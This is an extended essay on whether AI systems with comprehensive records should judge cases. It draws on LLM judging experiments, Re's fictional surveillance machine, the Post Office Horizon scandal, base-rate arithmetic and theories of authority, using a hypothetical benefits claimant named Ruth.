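An AI's legal advice can also depend on which model someone asks and how they phrase the question. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, a 2025 paper by John Rizner and Matthew Krzus, tested whether models would advise breaking a contract when the total gains would exceed the losses. According to the abstract in Private Law Theory, one model advised it 3.9% of the time and another always did. Telling a model to "act as an attorney" made some families of models more willing to recommend a breach and others less. A court choosing between these models would also be choosing how much weight to give a promise, even if it didn't realize this.

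The same difficulty affects the more modest use of AI to find the ordinary meaning of words in a statute. Supporters hope that a model trained on vast amounts of text can show how people use a word, leaving less room for the judge's own preferences. A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* concluded that the models fail as stand-ins for an ordinary reader because their designs contain random and arbitrary choices. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object that inferring ordinary meaning takes discretion whether or not a judge uses a model. A judge who uses one has to choose the model and the wording of the question, and the result may look more objective than it is.

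Human judges are susceptible to such effects too. Wills, a psychologist, cites research in which the order of the evidence influenced how legal professionals, including judges, assessed criminal cases. But anyone with access to an AI judge can test it thousands of times before a hearing. A department with many cases could learn which phrasing wins and use it in all of them, while Ruth would have one attempt. A court could run the same tests, though, and refuse to use a system that failed them.

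All these results come from models weaker than today's best, and the weaknesses may not all change in the same way as models improve. In the persuasion experiment, the large models were much more stable than the small ones, so instability may keep shrinking. Formalism, the habit of applying the rule whatever the circumstances, is less clearly a result of limited capability, since GPT-4o and the more capable GPT-5 both showed it.

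### Is departing from a rule an error?

According to a Washington Post column excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the war-crimes experiment reveals either the fallibility of human judges or their "superior wisdom". Posner leans towards the latter. He pointed out in his lecture that law students apply the law as rigidly as AI does, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. Norton and Rapoport (2025), a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, also raise the idea in *I'll Be the Judge of That!* that a judge's willingness to depart from a rule can be a strength.

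The argument for letting judges depart from rules is that nobody can write a rule that fits every case. A savings limit exists to keep public money for people who need it, but it can also exclude someone who is over the limit for only nine days while holding money for a funeral. A judge who sees this can serve the rule's purpose by not applying it. The models in Katz and Zamir's experiments mostly failed to depart from rules in this way, even in cases designed to bring out the conflict between a rule and its purpose.

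Others see such departures as the problem. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, argues that textualists, who want judges to apply the words of a statute as written, have no good reason to object to AI judges that do this better than humans. Kieffaber imagines a new democracy in which elected legislators write the laws and a state-run model called Judge.AI applies them. People could ask the model whether something was legal before they did it. If a law produced bad results, voters would know whom to blame and the legislature could change it.

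The most serious difficulty for this proposal is that a statute's words do not always settle a case. The 15 appeals in the persuasion experiment had divided experienced judges, and AI judges also split over them. If the interpretation of an unclear statute depends on the model, the legislators in Kieffaber's democracy have given part of their power to whoever trained Judge.AI. Kieffaber could reply that human judges already hold that power, and that one official model would at least interpret statutes the same way for everyone.

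The experiments offer little evidence that the judges were wise to depart from the rules. It would be easier to tell whether bending a rule was wise if judges did it openly, because lawyers could then challenge the reason and later courts could apply it to other people. In the war-crimes case, the judges left the defendant's character out of their reasons, which suggests that they either hadn't noticed its influence or didn't want to defend it. They did slightly better in the accident case, where sympathy for one party made no difference. But *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought, by Holger Spamann & Daniel M. Klerman* (Lutzi, 2023), the researchers' summary of the study on a specialist blog, reports some bias towards plaintiffs. It also reports that judges who should have applied the newer standard tended to follow the older fixed rule, which looks more like habit than wisdom.

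Both sides might accept machines applying clear rules while humans handle standards and exceptions. A paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026) proposes a way to identify which parts of a court's work high-performing models could do without violating due process. German law already draws a similar line for administrative decisions. But someone has to notice when a case that looks routine needs an exception. If the machine sorts the cases, its rigidity matters there too, because Ruth's funeral money would look like any other balance above £16,000.

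### Good opinions and legal reasons

Even if an AI judge's decisions were excellent, people would disagree about whether it had judged anything. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, argued in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that good output should be enough to count as judging. He proposed a competition in which AI and human judges write opinions on the same cases and expert readers compare them. If the AI regularly won, and its operators could protect it from hacking, people should in principle accept it as a judge, however it had produced the opinions. We similarly trust human judges based on what they write, since nobody can look inside their heads.

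Volokh's test no longer seems far-fetched. Posner said in his lecture that AI opinions can be hard to tell apart from human ones. But a persuasive opinion is weaker evidence of good judging than Volokh's test assumes. A capable model can write a fine opinion for either side of a hard case, and readers who see only one will not know that the other side would have won if its brief had come first. Volokh could respond by having the competition's organisers submit each case many times, change the order and wording, and penalise inconsistent results. His standard would still concern only what the system produces, and human judges would have to meet it too.

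In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi rejects the standard itself. Afrouzi argues that predicting an outcome from patterns in text differs from deciding a case for legal reasons, even if both produce the same words. When a judge writes that Ruth wins because the money belongs to her mother's estate, that fact is the judge's reason. On Afrouzi's view, a language model writes the same sentence because such sentences tend to follow such facts in its training text, so it has not decided the case.

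A model's explanation of its answer can't settle the matter because, as Posner notes, AI systems offer plausible legal arguments without any assurance that these led to the result. For example, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a blog post about *Judge AI*, concludes that AI should support human judgement because it cannot replicate everything of value in it. Claude wrote the post, and Posner and Saran edited it lightly. The argument may well be sound, but Claude's writing it is no evidence that Claude accepts it.

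Volokh's side can reasonably reply that human judges may fail Afrouzi's test too. The judges in the war-crimes case gave legal reasons that left out something that had influenced them. GPT-4o changed its decision when the precedent changed, but not when only the defendant's character did. If deciding for legal reasons means responding to what is legally relevant and nothing else, GPT-4o came closer to it than the judges did. A system that predicts text may also be able to reason, since predicting the next line of a legal argument well may require working out what follows from the earlier lines.

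Afrouzi's supporters can answer that a judge swayed by sympathy has failed at something judges are able to do. Colleagues can point out the failure, and the judge can recognise it and decide differently next time for that reason. Supporters can also argue that the legal reasons in a case stay the same whichever side speaks first, so a system whose answer changes when the arguments are swapped is responding to something other than those reasons.

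That last point could weaken as models improve. If a future model gave the same answer regardless of order, phrasing or advocate, the experiments would no longer count against it. Afrouzi's objection would remain, but it would then rest on the claim that people are owed a decision by someone who acts on reasons, even when a machine would reach the same result more reliably. No measure of accuracy can confirm or refute that claim, because it is about the right to decide.

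## What changes when the judge also holds the whole record?

In the experiments on AI judges, someone else had already chosen the facts, and the model only had to decide the case. A system with a comprehensive record would also search everyone's data for signs of a broken rule and gather the evidence before deciding what it proved. It would notice Ruth even if no neighbour had complained and no official had suspected her, because it would have checked everyone.

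Nobody has built such a system, and one of the most detailed accounts of one is mostly fiction. Richard Re's *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* (2016) is written as a speech from 2031. The speaker, John Watson, is a programmer who helped design "the Watcher", a machine that immediately reports who committed almost any crime. Re, an American law professor, adds a short conclusion about what the story suggests for the real world.

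### The Watcher

In the story, the Watcher goes online in 2026. It analyses almost everything that networks and government sensors record, but at first it is allowed to look only for violent felonies such as murder and rape, and for threats to national security. A week later, a group of fraudsters flees the country with thousands of people's retirement savings, and the public asks why the machine didn't stop them. Lawmakers extend it to every felony that carries at least ten years in prison. Then people accused of lesser crimes ask for searches that might prove their innocence. Refusing them is hard to justify, and the Watcher is soon answering thousands of queries about minor offences. Eventually it reports almost every kind of crime. Some critics want it to catch only one crime in three, but Watson doubts anyone could explain such a lottery to the victims.

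The Watcher has safeguards. Its code confines its reports to recent crimes and the evidence for them, so a curious police officer can't use it to look up a neighbour. Engineers test it with staged crimes. It publishes most of its findings online within 72 hours. It also reports anyone who tampers with it, since tampering is a crime, but it can't do this if the tampering disables it.

Many people expected total detection to make the law milder, and scholars have argued that it would. They suggest that harsh laws survive because the police enforce them mainly against people without influence. Re cites the legal scholar Jane Bambauer, who argued that lawmakers would reconsider an irrational law if a senator's daughter were as likely to be caught as anyone else.

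At first the prediction seems right, because the Watcher finds far more drug offenders than the prisons can hold. But it has also published their names, which makes them ineffective campaigners for changing the law. Those with money or connections seek leniency for themselves instead. Employers and parents like knowing who uses drugs, and a television programme invites viewers to vote on who deserves punishment. Many people stop offending because they expect to be caught, which makes it affordable to punish the rest. The federal government spares most of the early drug offenders from prison but keeps or raises most penalties.

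The Watcher also changes what the law prohibits. It has difficulty identifying crimes that depend on a state of mind, so legislators redefine them by what it can observe. They also create "warning sign" offences, such as transporting ammunition more than a mile without registering the trip online, so that the Watcher can report people before they do anything worse. Because detecting one more offence takes almost no extra resources, some propose bans on lateness and on failing to brush one's teeth twice a day.

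A benefits office might be tempted to change Ruth's residence rule in the same way. Whether she has moved abroad depends on where she has made her home, which is much harder to compute than the number of nights her phone spent in Spain. A rule based on the phone would be more predictable, but it would also treat a woman who spent four months in Spain nursing a relative as having moved abroad.

The story's courts at first accept the Watcher as a reasonable search, though they forbid its use against political dissent and don't allow arrests based on predictions alone. In *Hyde v. United States*, an invented case about a tax deduction for people who eat enough vegetables, the Supreme Court goes further and rules that the government may use the Watcher only to enforce prohibitions that are "well-tailored to achieve a substantial governmental interest". It reasons that imperfect surveillance had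 always left people room to experiment in private with unusual politics, religion and sex, sometimes by breaking laws that later generations abandoned.

By 2031, prosecutors have lost much of their power. Legislatures decide what the Watcher looks for, and a prosecutor who drops a case must do so publicly. Because the Watcher establishes the facts, guilt is rarely in doubt, so defence lawyers ask for mercy. They tell juries how harsh the sentence would be, and juries increasingly acquit people who plainly broke the law, a practice called nullification. Legislatures respond by reducing mandatory minimum sentences, which also gives judges more room for leniency.

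Re argues for some of these steps and only imagines others.

| Step in the story | Argued or imagined? |
|---|---|
| Governments adopt near-perfect surveillance once they can | Argued: the promise of security would be too attractive to resist |
| It spreads from grave to petty crimes | Partly argued: the events are invented, but Re cites a scholar who predicted such pressure |
| The criminal law stays about as harsh | Argued: stigma and public alarm would protect existing laws |
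| Crime falls until nearly full enforcement is affordable | Imagined |
| Legislators write more detailed and intrusive rules | Argued: detection would become cheap |
| Courts limit which laws the machine may enforce | Argued as a possibility; *Hyde* is imagined |
| Power moves from prosecutors to legislatures | Argued |
| Judges and juries become the main source of mercy | Argued as a possibility, if the public demands it |
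| The machine is right about 99% of the time | Imagined |

Even the steps that are argued for are political forecasts without supporting data. The prediction that the record will be put to new uses is among the more believable, since the US government has already tried to use addresses from tax files for immigration enforcement. Of the imagined steps, the machine's accuracy matters most, because trials can be about mercy alone only if nobody needs to dispute the facts.

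### When the record is wrong

British courts have already treated a computer's records as fact, with terrible results. Subpostmasters, who are mostly self-employed, run local Post Office branches and had to make good any shortfall in their accounts. In 1999 the Post Office began moving those accounts to a computer system called Horizon, which sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on the basis of Horizon evidence, the Law Gazette reports. That is more than fifty a year. The average in the years before Horizon was six, according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*.

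A change in the law of evidence helped the prosecutors. Under Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who used a computer record in a criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted on replacing this requirement with a presumption that computers work unless there is evidence otherwise. The Post Office supported the change and called the existing rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". In 1999, the year Horizon arrived, Parliament voted to repeal Section 69.

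In principle, a subpostmaster could rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, and the prosecution would then have to prove that the system had worked. But subpostmasters were not IT experts or forensic accountants, as Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out, so they had little chance of finding such evidence. Fujitsu, which built Horizon, kept a log of known errors, but the Post Office resisted disclosing it until subpostmasters sued as a group. In December 2019 the High Court found that software errors had caused false shortfalls. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute in 2024.

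The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Ruth's benefit, prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over alleged benefit fraud, with support from the Post Office. It had still not finished reviewing those prosecutions in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

The presumption has survived so far. The government asked for views on it in January 2025, in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). On 10 March 2026 a Labour peer, Baroness Chakrabarti, proposed an amendment that would have abolished it and let courts admit computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew the amendment because the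 minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, objected that new court rules would leave the "absurdity" of the presumption in place. He noted that France, Germany and India require more proof that digital evidence is reliable, and that their criminal courts still function.

In May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the court rules, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) also record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. The concern is reasonable, since many prosecutions now involve data from phones or payments. The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, did not include the change.

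The reform might not help someone like Ruth even if it succeeds. According to the Expert Witness Institute, the ministry wants it to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. A fraud score would count as generated, but a bank balance or a flight booking probably would not. Yet simple records can also mislead, as HMRC's travel data did. And the government's review concerns criminal trials, whereas Ruth's appeal would go to a benefits tribunal.

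Probable Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, warns that courts now receive AI outputs that are only probabilities, such as the results of biometric matching. Such a system can work as designed and still identify the wrong person, so presuming that it was "working properly" does little to establish that its answer is true.

### Why most of the people flagged could be innocent

Suppose the record is accurate and a good system searches it to check a million people, 1% of whom are guilty of some offence. The system catches 90% of the guilty and wrongly flags only 1% of the innocent.

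| | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Flagged | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 980,100 |

The system flags 18,900 people, of whom only 9,000, just under 48%, are guilty. The innocent outnumber the guilty by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among the innocent produces more flags than a high detection rate among the guilty.

In general, the share of flags that are right is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of people who are guilty, *c* the share of the guilty whom the system catches and *f* the share of the innocent whom it wrongly flags. For 99% of flags to be right, the system could make only one false flag for every 99 correct ones. With 9,000 correct flags, it could make about 91 false ones, less than a hundredth as many as it makes now. That is one for roughly every 10,900 of the 990,000 innocent people.

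Re's story shows how easily people could confuse the two percentages. Watson boasts that the Watcher's "false positive rate" stays below 1%. Statisticians normally use that phrase to mean the share of innocent people whom a test flags, but Watson seems to mean the share of the Watcher's reports that are wrong, since human experts agree with about 99% of them. If a government bought a system with a false positive rate of 1% in the usual sense, it might expect 99% of the system's accusations to be right, but more than half would be wrong.

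The problem is worse for rare crimes. If only one person in 10,000 is guilty, the same system flags 90 guilty people and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. The Watcher begins with murder and terrorism, the crimes for which voters would most want such a machine. False flags would most outnumber correct ones for these crimes, and would also do the most harm.

A comprehensive record also lets the judge check everyone against many rules at once. Suppose the system wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000 under each of 100 rules. If the errors are unrelated, nearly one in ten people who have broken none of the rules will still be flagged at least once.

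The search can still be useful. Although HMRC confirmed only a minority of its travel-data matches, they were a reasonable list of people to ask. HMRC's mistake was to stop people's payments before asking them.

### Clearing the innocent and exposing the powerful

The same arithmetic supports using the record once there is already a reason to suspect someone. Suppose the police have identified 1,000 suspects in some other way, and half of them are guilty. The system whose flags were wrong more than half the time now flags 450 guilty people and 5 innocent ones, so about 99% of its flags are right. It leaves the other 495 innocent suspects unflagged, along with 50 guilty ones, so not being flagged is useful evidence for the defence but doesn't prove innocence.

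A complete record could help innocent people clear themselves, a benefit that people who worry about surveillance often overlook. Someone whom a witness has mistaken for a robber could use data from her phone, her bus ticket and a shop's camera to show that she was across town. In Re's story, the Watcher's reach extends to petty offences partly because of the demand to clear the innocent, which due process and common sense both seem to support. But nobody knows in advance who will need an alibi, so the state has to keep data on everyone.

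Victims also have a claim to see the law enforced. The police may spend months on a murder but have little time for a stolen bicycle, even when a camera filmed the thief. Antoin O Lachtnain, director of the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland, acknowledges that such losses do real harm. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, he also argues that selective enforcement is arbitrary and often discriminatory, so enforcing every law equally would in one sense be fairer.

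A full record could also reach people whom ordinary investigation misses. The Watcher identifies crime bosses who never go near a crime scene, makes it very hard to hide income from the tax authority, and reports police officers who use excessive force, even when no colleague testifies against them. *Now?* (Capers, 2025) takes a similar possibility seriously in the real world. Bennett Capers, a Black American legal scholar, has suggested using technology to reduce crime and police violence and to make policing less dependent on race. But Capers also fears that current policing technology perpetuates bias, and argues that the people most burdened by policing should have a say in which technology the police use.

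Whether the powerful are exposed depends on who runs the searches and who sees the results. Horizon's error log could have helped the subpostmasters years earlier, but the organisation accusing them controlled access to it. If everyone is searched for everything, as O Lachtnain points out, almost everyone will turn out to be guilty of something. An official who is free to choose which cases to pursue would then have a genuine charge against almost any opponent. The Watcher avoids this by publishing nearly all its findings, but that exposes every petty offender to neighbours and employers before any court has heard the case.

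### Separating the investigator from the judge

Most legal systems try to keep the person who builds a case from also judging it. Someone who has spent months collecting evidence against a suspect tends to see new evidence as confirmation. Even some countries where a judge leads the investigation forbid that judge to try the case. In *De Cubber v Belgium* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of the right to an impartial tribunal because one of the three trial judges had earlier investigated the defendant. American federal agencies may both investigate people and rule on their cases, but in formal hearings the staff who investigated a case generally may not help decide it.

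The Post Office held too many of these roles at once to be safe. It owned the record, investigated its own losses and brought many of the prosecutions itself. The courts were independent, but much of the benefit was lost because judges had to presume that computers work and accept the disputed record unless the accused could discredit it.

There is a statistical reason to separate the roles even for a machine, which has no reputation to protect and may not become attached to a theory as a detective does. Suppose a second check, just as accurate as the first, reviews the 18,900 people flagged in the earlier example. If its errors are unrelated to those of the first check, it flags 8,100 of the guilty people again but only 99 of the innocent, so almost 99% of the remaining flags are right. If it reads the same record in the same way, it repeats the first check's mistakes and may flag all 9,900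 innocent people again. Two systems built on the same model could easily do this. For example, if Ruth paid cash for her ferry ticket home, both would find a record of her flight to Spain but none of her return.

A useful second check therefore needs evidence from outside the record, or at least a different way of reading it. Ruth could supply such evidence by producing the paper ticket at an appeal. The state could also use one system to search the record and another to judge, and give the judging system only the case file that both sides have seen.

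The limited file would also keep out information that courts don't want judges to consider. Judges and juries are not supposed to rely on a confession that police obtained by force, or on what a defendant told a lawyer in confidence. A human judge who accidentally learns of either may have to withdraw from the case. A system that had searched all of Ruth's messages before the hearing would already have processed the ones to her lawyer, and it would be hard to show that they had not affected its decision.

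A shared record can also weaken the separation between spying and policing. Intelligence agencies often work with less outside scrutiny than the police because they deal with secret threats. O Lachtnain warns that sharing cameras and databases between the two could combine the secrecy of intelligence work with the police's power to arrest. A defendant might then face a charge that began with a search nobody was willing to describe in court.

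### Why the law forgets

The law also limits how long the past can count against someone. In England, prosecutors generally have six months to bring a minor charge, although serious crimes usually have no time limit. Most federal crimes in the United States have a five-year limit. Time limits encourage the authorities to act promptly and eventually let people stop worrying about an old mistake. They also protect defendants from facing a charge after witnesses have forgotten what happened and documents have disappeared.

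That last reason would still apply to a comprehensive record, even though data doesn't fade, because the record preserves some kinds of evidence better than others. Ten years from now, it would still contain Ruth's message that she "basically lives here now," but not the conversation that made it a joke. Her sister might not remember that conversation, so the record would help the state more than Ruth.

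Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 restricts the use of old convictions but doesn't require the police to delete them. A conviction with a prison sentence of a year or less normally becomes "spent" twelve months after the sentence ends, if the person isn't convicted again. After that, the person can usually leave it out when an employer asks, and civil courts and tribunals usually can't hear evidence of it. Exceptions include many jobs with children. Many American states similarly seal some old convictions from public view.

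A judging system could break such a rule without anyone noticing. Even if its designers hid a person's conviction from it, the system might infer the conviction from an eighteen-month gap in rent payments and phone use, and treat that person as less trustworthy. To enforce the 1974 Act, officials would have to check whether people with spent convictions got worse decisions than otherwise similar people.

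European data protection law goes further and gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, such as when an organisation no longer needs it. The right is much weaker against the state, because it doesn't apply where an authority needs the data to carry out a public task or pursue a legal claim. Human rights law also limits what the state can keep. In *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain could not indefinitely keep the fingerprints and DNA of people it had suspected but never convicted.

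O Lachtnain suggests deleting some data after set periods, or requiring a judge's approval before the authorities can see it. Deletion protects people even from a future government that ignores the rules, but it also destroys data that could give someone an alibi. Requiring approval preserves that data, but the protection then depends on whoever controls access to it.

The European Convention on Human Rights and the US Constitution also forbid punishing someone for conduct that was not a crime at the time. In *Stogner v. California* (2003), the US Supreme Court extended this protection to time limits, holding that a state could not revive a prosecution after the limit had run out.

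These protections leave gaps that matter more when the record is full. Capers asks what near-total surveillance means in American states that have criminalised abortion. A woman who had an abortion when it was legal can't be punished for it under a later law, but prosecutors might use her old messages and purchases as evidence about a later pregnancy. The ban on retroactive punishment also covers only punishment, so a housing office or immigration service that adopted a stricter standard of good character might still apply it to things people did years earlier. Better software can also find old offences that nobody could have detected when they happened. Because the law would not have changed, only a time limit would protect the people who committed them.

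### Who decides on mercy

In the Watcher's world, humans decide whether to grant mercy at the end of the process. Watson thinks this keeps the public involved in criminal justice and provides a safeguard if the machine makes a mistake. It would also partly address the worry about rigid AI judges, since a jury could excuse the person who briefly broke the savings rule because of their mother's funeral money.

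Mercy is a poor protection against error, though. Someone who asks for it usually has to accept the accusation and show remorse, but an innocent person needs to dispute the facts. Some subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop a charge of theft, which carried a greater risk of prison. A court that thought the record nearly infallible would put the same pressure on everyone the machine had wrongly accused, and might see an honest denial as a refusal to take responsibility.

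Facts and mercy are also harder to separate than the story suggests. Whether Ruth meant to deceive the office is a question of fact, but answering it involves much of what a merciful judge would consider, including her grief and her confusion about the estate. If the machine has already found that she acted dishonestly, the human has few grounds left for mercy.

Mercy can also be unfair. The federal judges in the war-crimes experiment responded to whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, and a comprehensive record would give both sides a lifetime of material on this. Wealthy defendants could pay someone to search it for acts of kindness. One remedy would be to require reasons for leniency, so that others in the same position could ask for the same treatment, but juries normally don't give reasons.

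Administration has no jury. The Department for Work and Pensions can waive an overpayment debt in exceptional circumstances, but claimants normally have to request the waiver and provide evidence. A system that searched everyone's accounts would create many more such debts, and the department would need enough officials with the time and authority to decide which ones to waive.

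## Would better decisions give an AI the right to decide?

Suppose an AI system decided benefit claims more accurately than any official and waived debts wherever a wise official would have. Some philosophers think this could give it authority over claimants. Others would call it an excellent adviser that would have authority only if someone with the right to appoint it did so. The second view is stronger, because deciding well does not by itself give anyone the right to decide, and because the people under the system may be unable to tell whether its decisions are right. Even so, good results can be a reason to appoint an AI, and a court that decided badly enough would lose its claim to obedience.

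### Authority as a service

The leading case for authority based on results comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who called it the service conception because an authority must serve the people it directs. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, identifies three conditions that Raz clearly set. First, a directive binds someone only if she is likely to comply better with the reasons she already has by treating it as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Second, complying with those reasons must matter more in that case than deciding for herself. Third, the authority must base its directives on an attempt to weigh those reasons, so it can't use her to pursue its own aims.

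A binding directive replaces some of Ruth's own reasons. If an accountant tells her that she owes £400, she can weigh that opinion against her own estimate of £350, but if a legitimate authority rules that she owes £400, she should pay it. Raz allowed exceptions for clear mistakes, but if Ruth reopened every ruling she doubted, she would lose the advantage of following an authority that is right more often than she is.

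Ruth already has reason to claim no more than the law allows, since other people pay for the benefit. Suppose she takes a part-time job and has to work out her entitlement for a month when her employer paid her twice. She might easily get it wrong, while the system almost never would. If she accepts its figure, she does what she already ought to do, and she loses nothing valuable by not doing the sum herself. The service conception succeeds here, and perhaps even more clearly for the officials who handle her claim, because their job is to pay people what the law gives them. But an official's duty to follow the system does not by itself give Ruth a duty to follow it.

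The system's authority extends only as far as the service it provides. Ruth knows better than any record whether she came home by ferry, so the system may have no authority over her on that question, although it might have some over a claimant who was confused or lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz accepted that authority varies from person to person in this way, and he doubted that states have all the authority they claim. This variation would be awkward for a court, because its judgments have to bind both sides whatever each of them knows. Some decisions are also Ruth's to make, even if she makes them badly. A system that had read all her messages might correctly predict that she would be happier in Spain, but it would have no authority to send her there.

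Raz also thought that much of a government's authority comes from its ability to coordinate people. Someone has to settle whether the savings limit is £16,000 or £17,000, and everyone is better off with one answer. This argument gives an AI little claim to authority, because Parliament already sets the limit.

### Results without a right to rule

Critics of Raz have looked for cases where following someone's orders produces better results but that person plainly has no authority. In the philosopher Stephen Darwall's example, a client would make more money by following her financial adviser's instructions than by trusting her own judgement, yet the adviser can't demand that she obey, and she doesn't have to answer to him if she buys the wrong shares. Raz could reply that she is free not to pursue more money, so the instructions are only recommendations. He also held that his theory explains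 how an authority can create duties, which is different from having a right to rule. That second reply leaves out much of what a benefits office does, since the office demands repayment and can penalise people who refuse.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano describes George, who opposes the Nazis but agrees to run one of their weapons factories because he would run it worse than anyone else they could appoint. By following their orders he slows production, which is what he has most reason to do, so Raz's test seems to give the Nazis authority over him. Nathan Adams would repair the test by also requiring an authority to be trustworthy and to recognise its responsibility for the duties it imposes. An AI's record might show that it was reliable, but showing that it recognised any responsibility would be much harder.

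A. John Simmons imagines a state that annexes part of a neighbouring country against the inhabitants' will and then governs them well. Most people think the annexing state still has no right to rule. If better decisions were enough, a foreign government with a more accurate AI could legitimately take over Ruth's claim. People who base authority on the good a state does reply that we object because real annexations bring violence and injustice. But a foreign benefits tribunal might bring neither, and it would still seem to have no right to decide her case. Anna Stilz explains the objection better by arguing that people have an interest in living under institutions that in some way reflect their own judgements and priorities.

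### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), Estlund accepts that political questions can have better and worse answers and that some people know the answers better than others. But knowing what should be done does not by itself establish who should decide. In *On Bosses* (2006), part of an online Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he says, though, that the question "What makes you boss?" sometimes has a satisfactory answer.

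Estlund requires that every qualified point of view be able to accept the answer. He disqualifies some views, such as a belief that one race may rule another, but a mistaken view can still qualify. Even if the pope knew God's will, this would not justify forcing atheists to follow Catholic doctrine. By this standard, an AI's authority would depend on what it claimed to know. Hardly any reasonable person would deny that it can multiply, so a claim to skill at arithmetic might meet the condition. A claim to know how far Ruth's grief excused a late reply probably would not.

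Results still matter to Estlund, because if fairness were enough, a coin toss would do. He uses the jury as his model. Even if a jury is wrong, other people have a duty not to privately punish someone it acquits, and the jailer has a duty not to release someone it convicts. Verdicts create these duties partly because evidence, cross-examination and discussion tend to make them correct. An AI tribunal that people had good reason to accept might therefore bind Ruth even when it mistook her mother's money for hers, but a more accurate tribunal would not bind her if reasonable people had good grounds to reject it.

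The test's weak point is deciding whose objections count. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan suspected that the test came close to a circular defense of democracy. Other critics doubt that anyone can draw a principled line between qualified and disqualified views.

### Finding the expert

Daniel Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* (2016) rejects rule by experts without using Estlund's test. Like Raz, Viehoff starts from the idea that obeying an expert can make up for one's own bad judgement. If someone on a plane has a heart attack and another passenger is a doctor, you should follow the doctor's instructions on how to help, because you already have a duty to help. But this works only if you can tell who the doctor is.

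Suppose Ruth would answer 80% of a set of questions correctly on her own, and an expert would answer 95% correctly. If the other candidates she might obey were always wrong, she would have to pick the expert more than 84% of the time (0.80 ÷ 0.95) to gain from obeying. If they were right half the time, the threshold would fall to about 67%. In general, she gains if *q* > (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*), where *q* is how often she picks the expert, *s* is her own accuracy, *a* is the expert's and *b* is the other candidates'. Viehoff requires her to be better at identifying the authority than at judging the question itself, which is too demanding when the other candidates would also often be right.

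A political authority also has to bind most people in a country, so most of them must have reason to follow the same expert. Viehoff thinks this is very unlikely, because a government has to weigh competing moral claims and people would choose moral experts whose judgements seem right to them. People with different values would therefore choose different experts. For example, two parents in a custody dispute might trust different companies' models because they disagree about which model's earlier rulings were wise.

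People could instead follow an expert without knowing why they should, as a young child follows a parent. A government might give the best system an official seal and teach everyone to obey whatever carries it. People would benefit as long as the seal went to the best system. But human rulers receive money and respect, which attract people who want the position but lack the expertise, and subjects who recognise only the seal won't notice when such a person takes over. An AI has no use for a salary, but its supplier wants money and could keep the seal after an update that made the decisions worse.

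Viehoff's argument allows for an AI judge. He distinguishes a duty to obey experts because of their expertise from a reason to appoint them to an office that already has authority. A judge's orders bind because of the office, even if a better candidate was passed over. Being the best candidate doesn't create a right to the job, since a prize or a letter of congratulation could honour the same ability. But those who fill an office have some reason to prefer reliable people, and Ruth can benefit from their choice even if she can't assess it. If Parliament put an AI in a tribunal, accuracy would be Parliament's reason for choosing the system, but Ruth would owe obedience because of the law that set up the tribunal.

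Other reasons could still outweigh that reason. Viehoff says it has to be weighed against the value of people making decisions as equals. He also warns that a rule meant to last for decades may select for abilities that suit today's problems and exclude abilities that a later generation needs.

### Dahl's guardians

In *Democracy and its critics* (1989), the American political scientist Robert Dahl calls rule by people who supposedly know best "guardianship". He thought guardians would need moral knowledge, practical knowledge of how to achieve the public good, and virtue, meaning the ability and the will to pursue that good. According to Rost, Dahl considered these demands practically impossible to meet and found no group that had met them. Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, lists two further arguments of Dahl's: an elite that the people do not control may fail to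 act on the moral truth even if it knows it, and only the people can say who belongs to the elite.

The objection about practical knowledge would be much weaker against an advanced AI with a comprehensive record. Such a system might know what happened to every family whose payments stopped, which no minister has ever known. Like any human government, it would still have to estimate what would have happened if the payments had continued.

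A record can show how much fraud the bank checks prevent, but not how much privacy people should give up to prevent it, which is a moral question. An AI might reason about that question better than any human, but people who disagreed with it would have no agreed way to tell whether it did.

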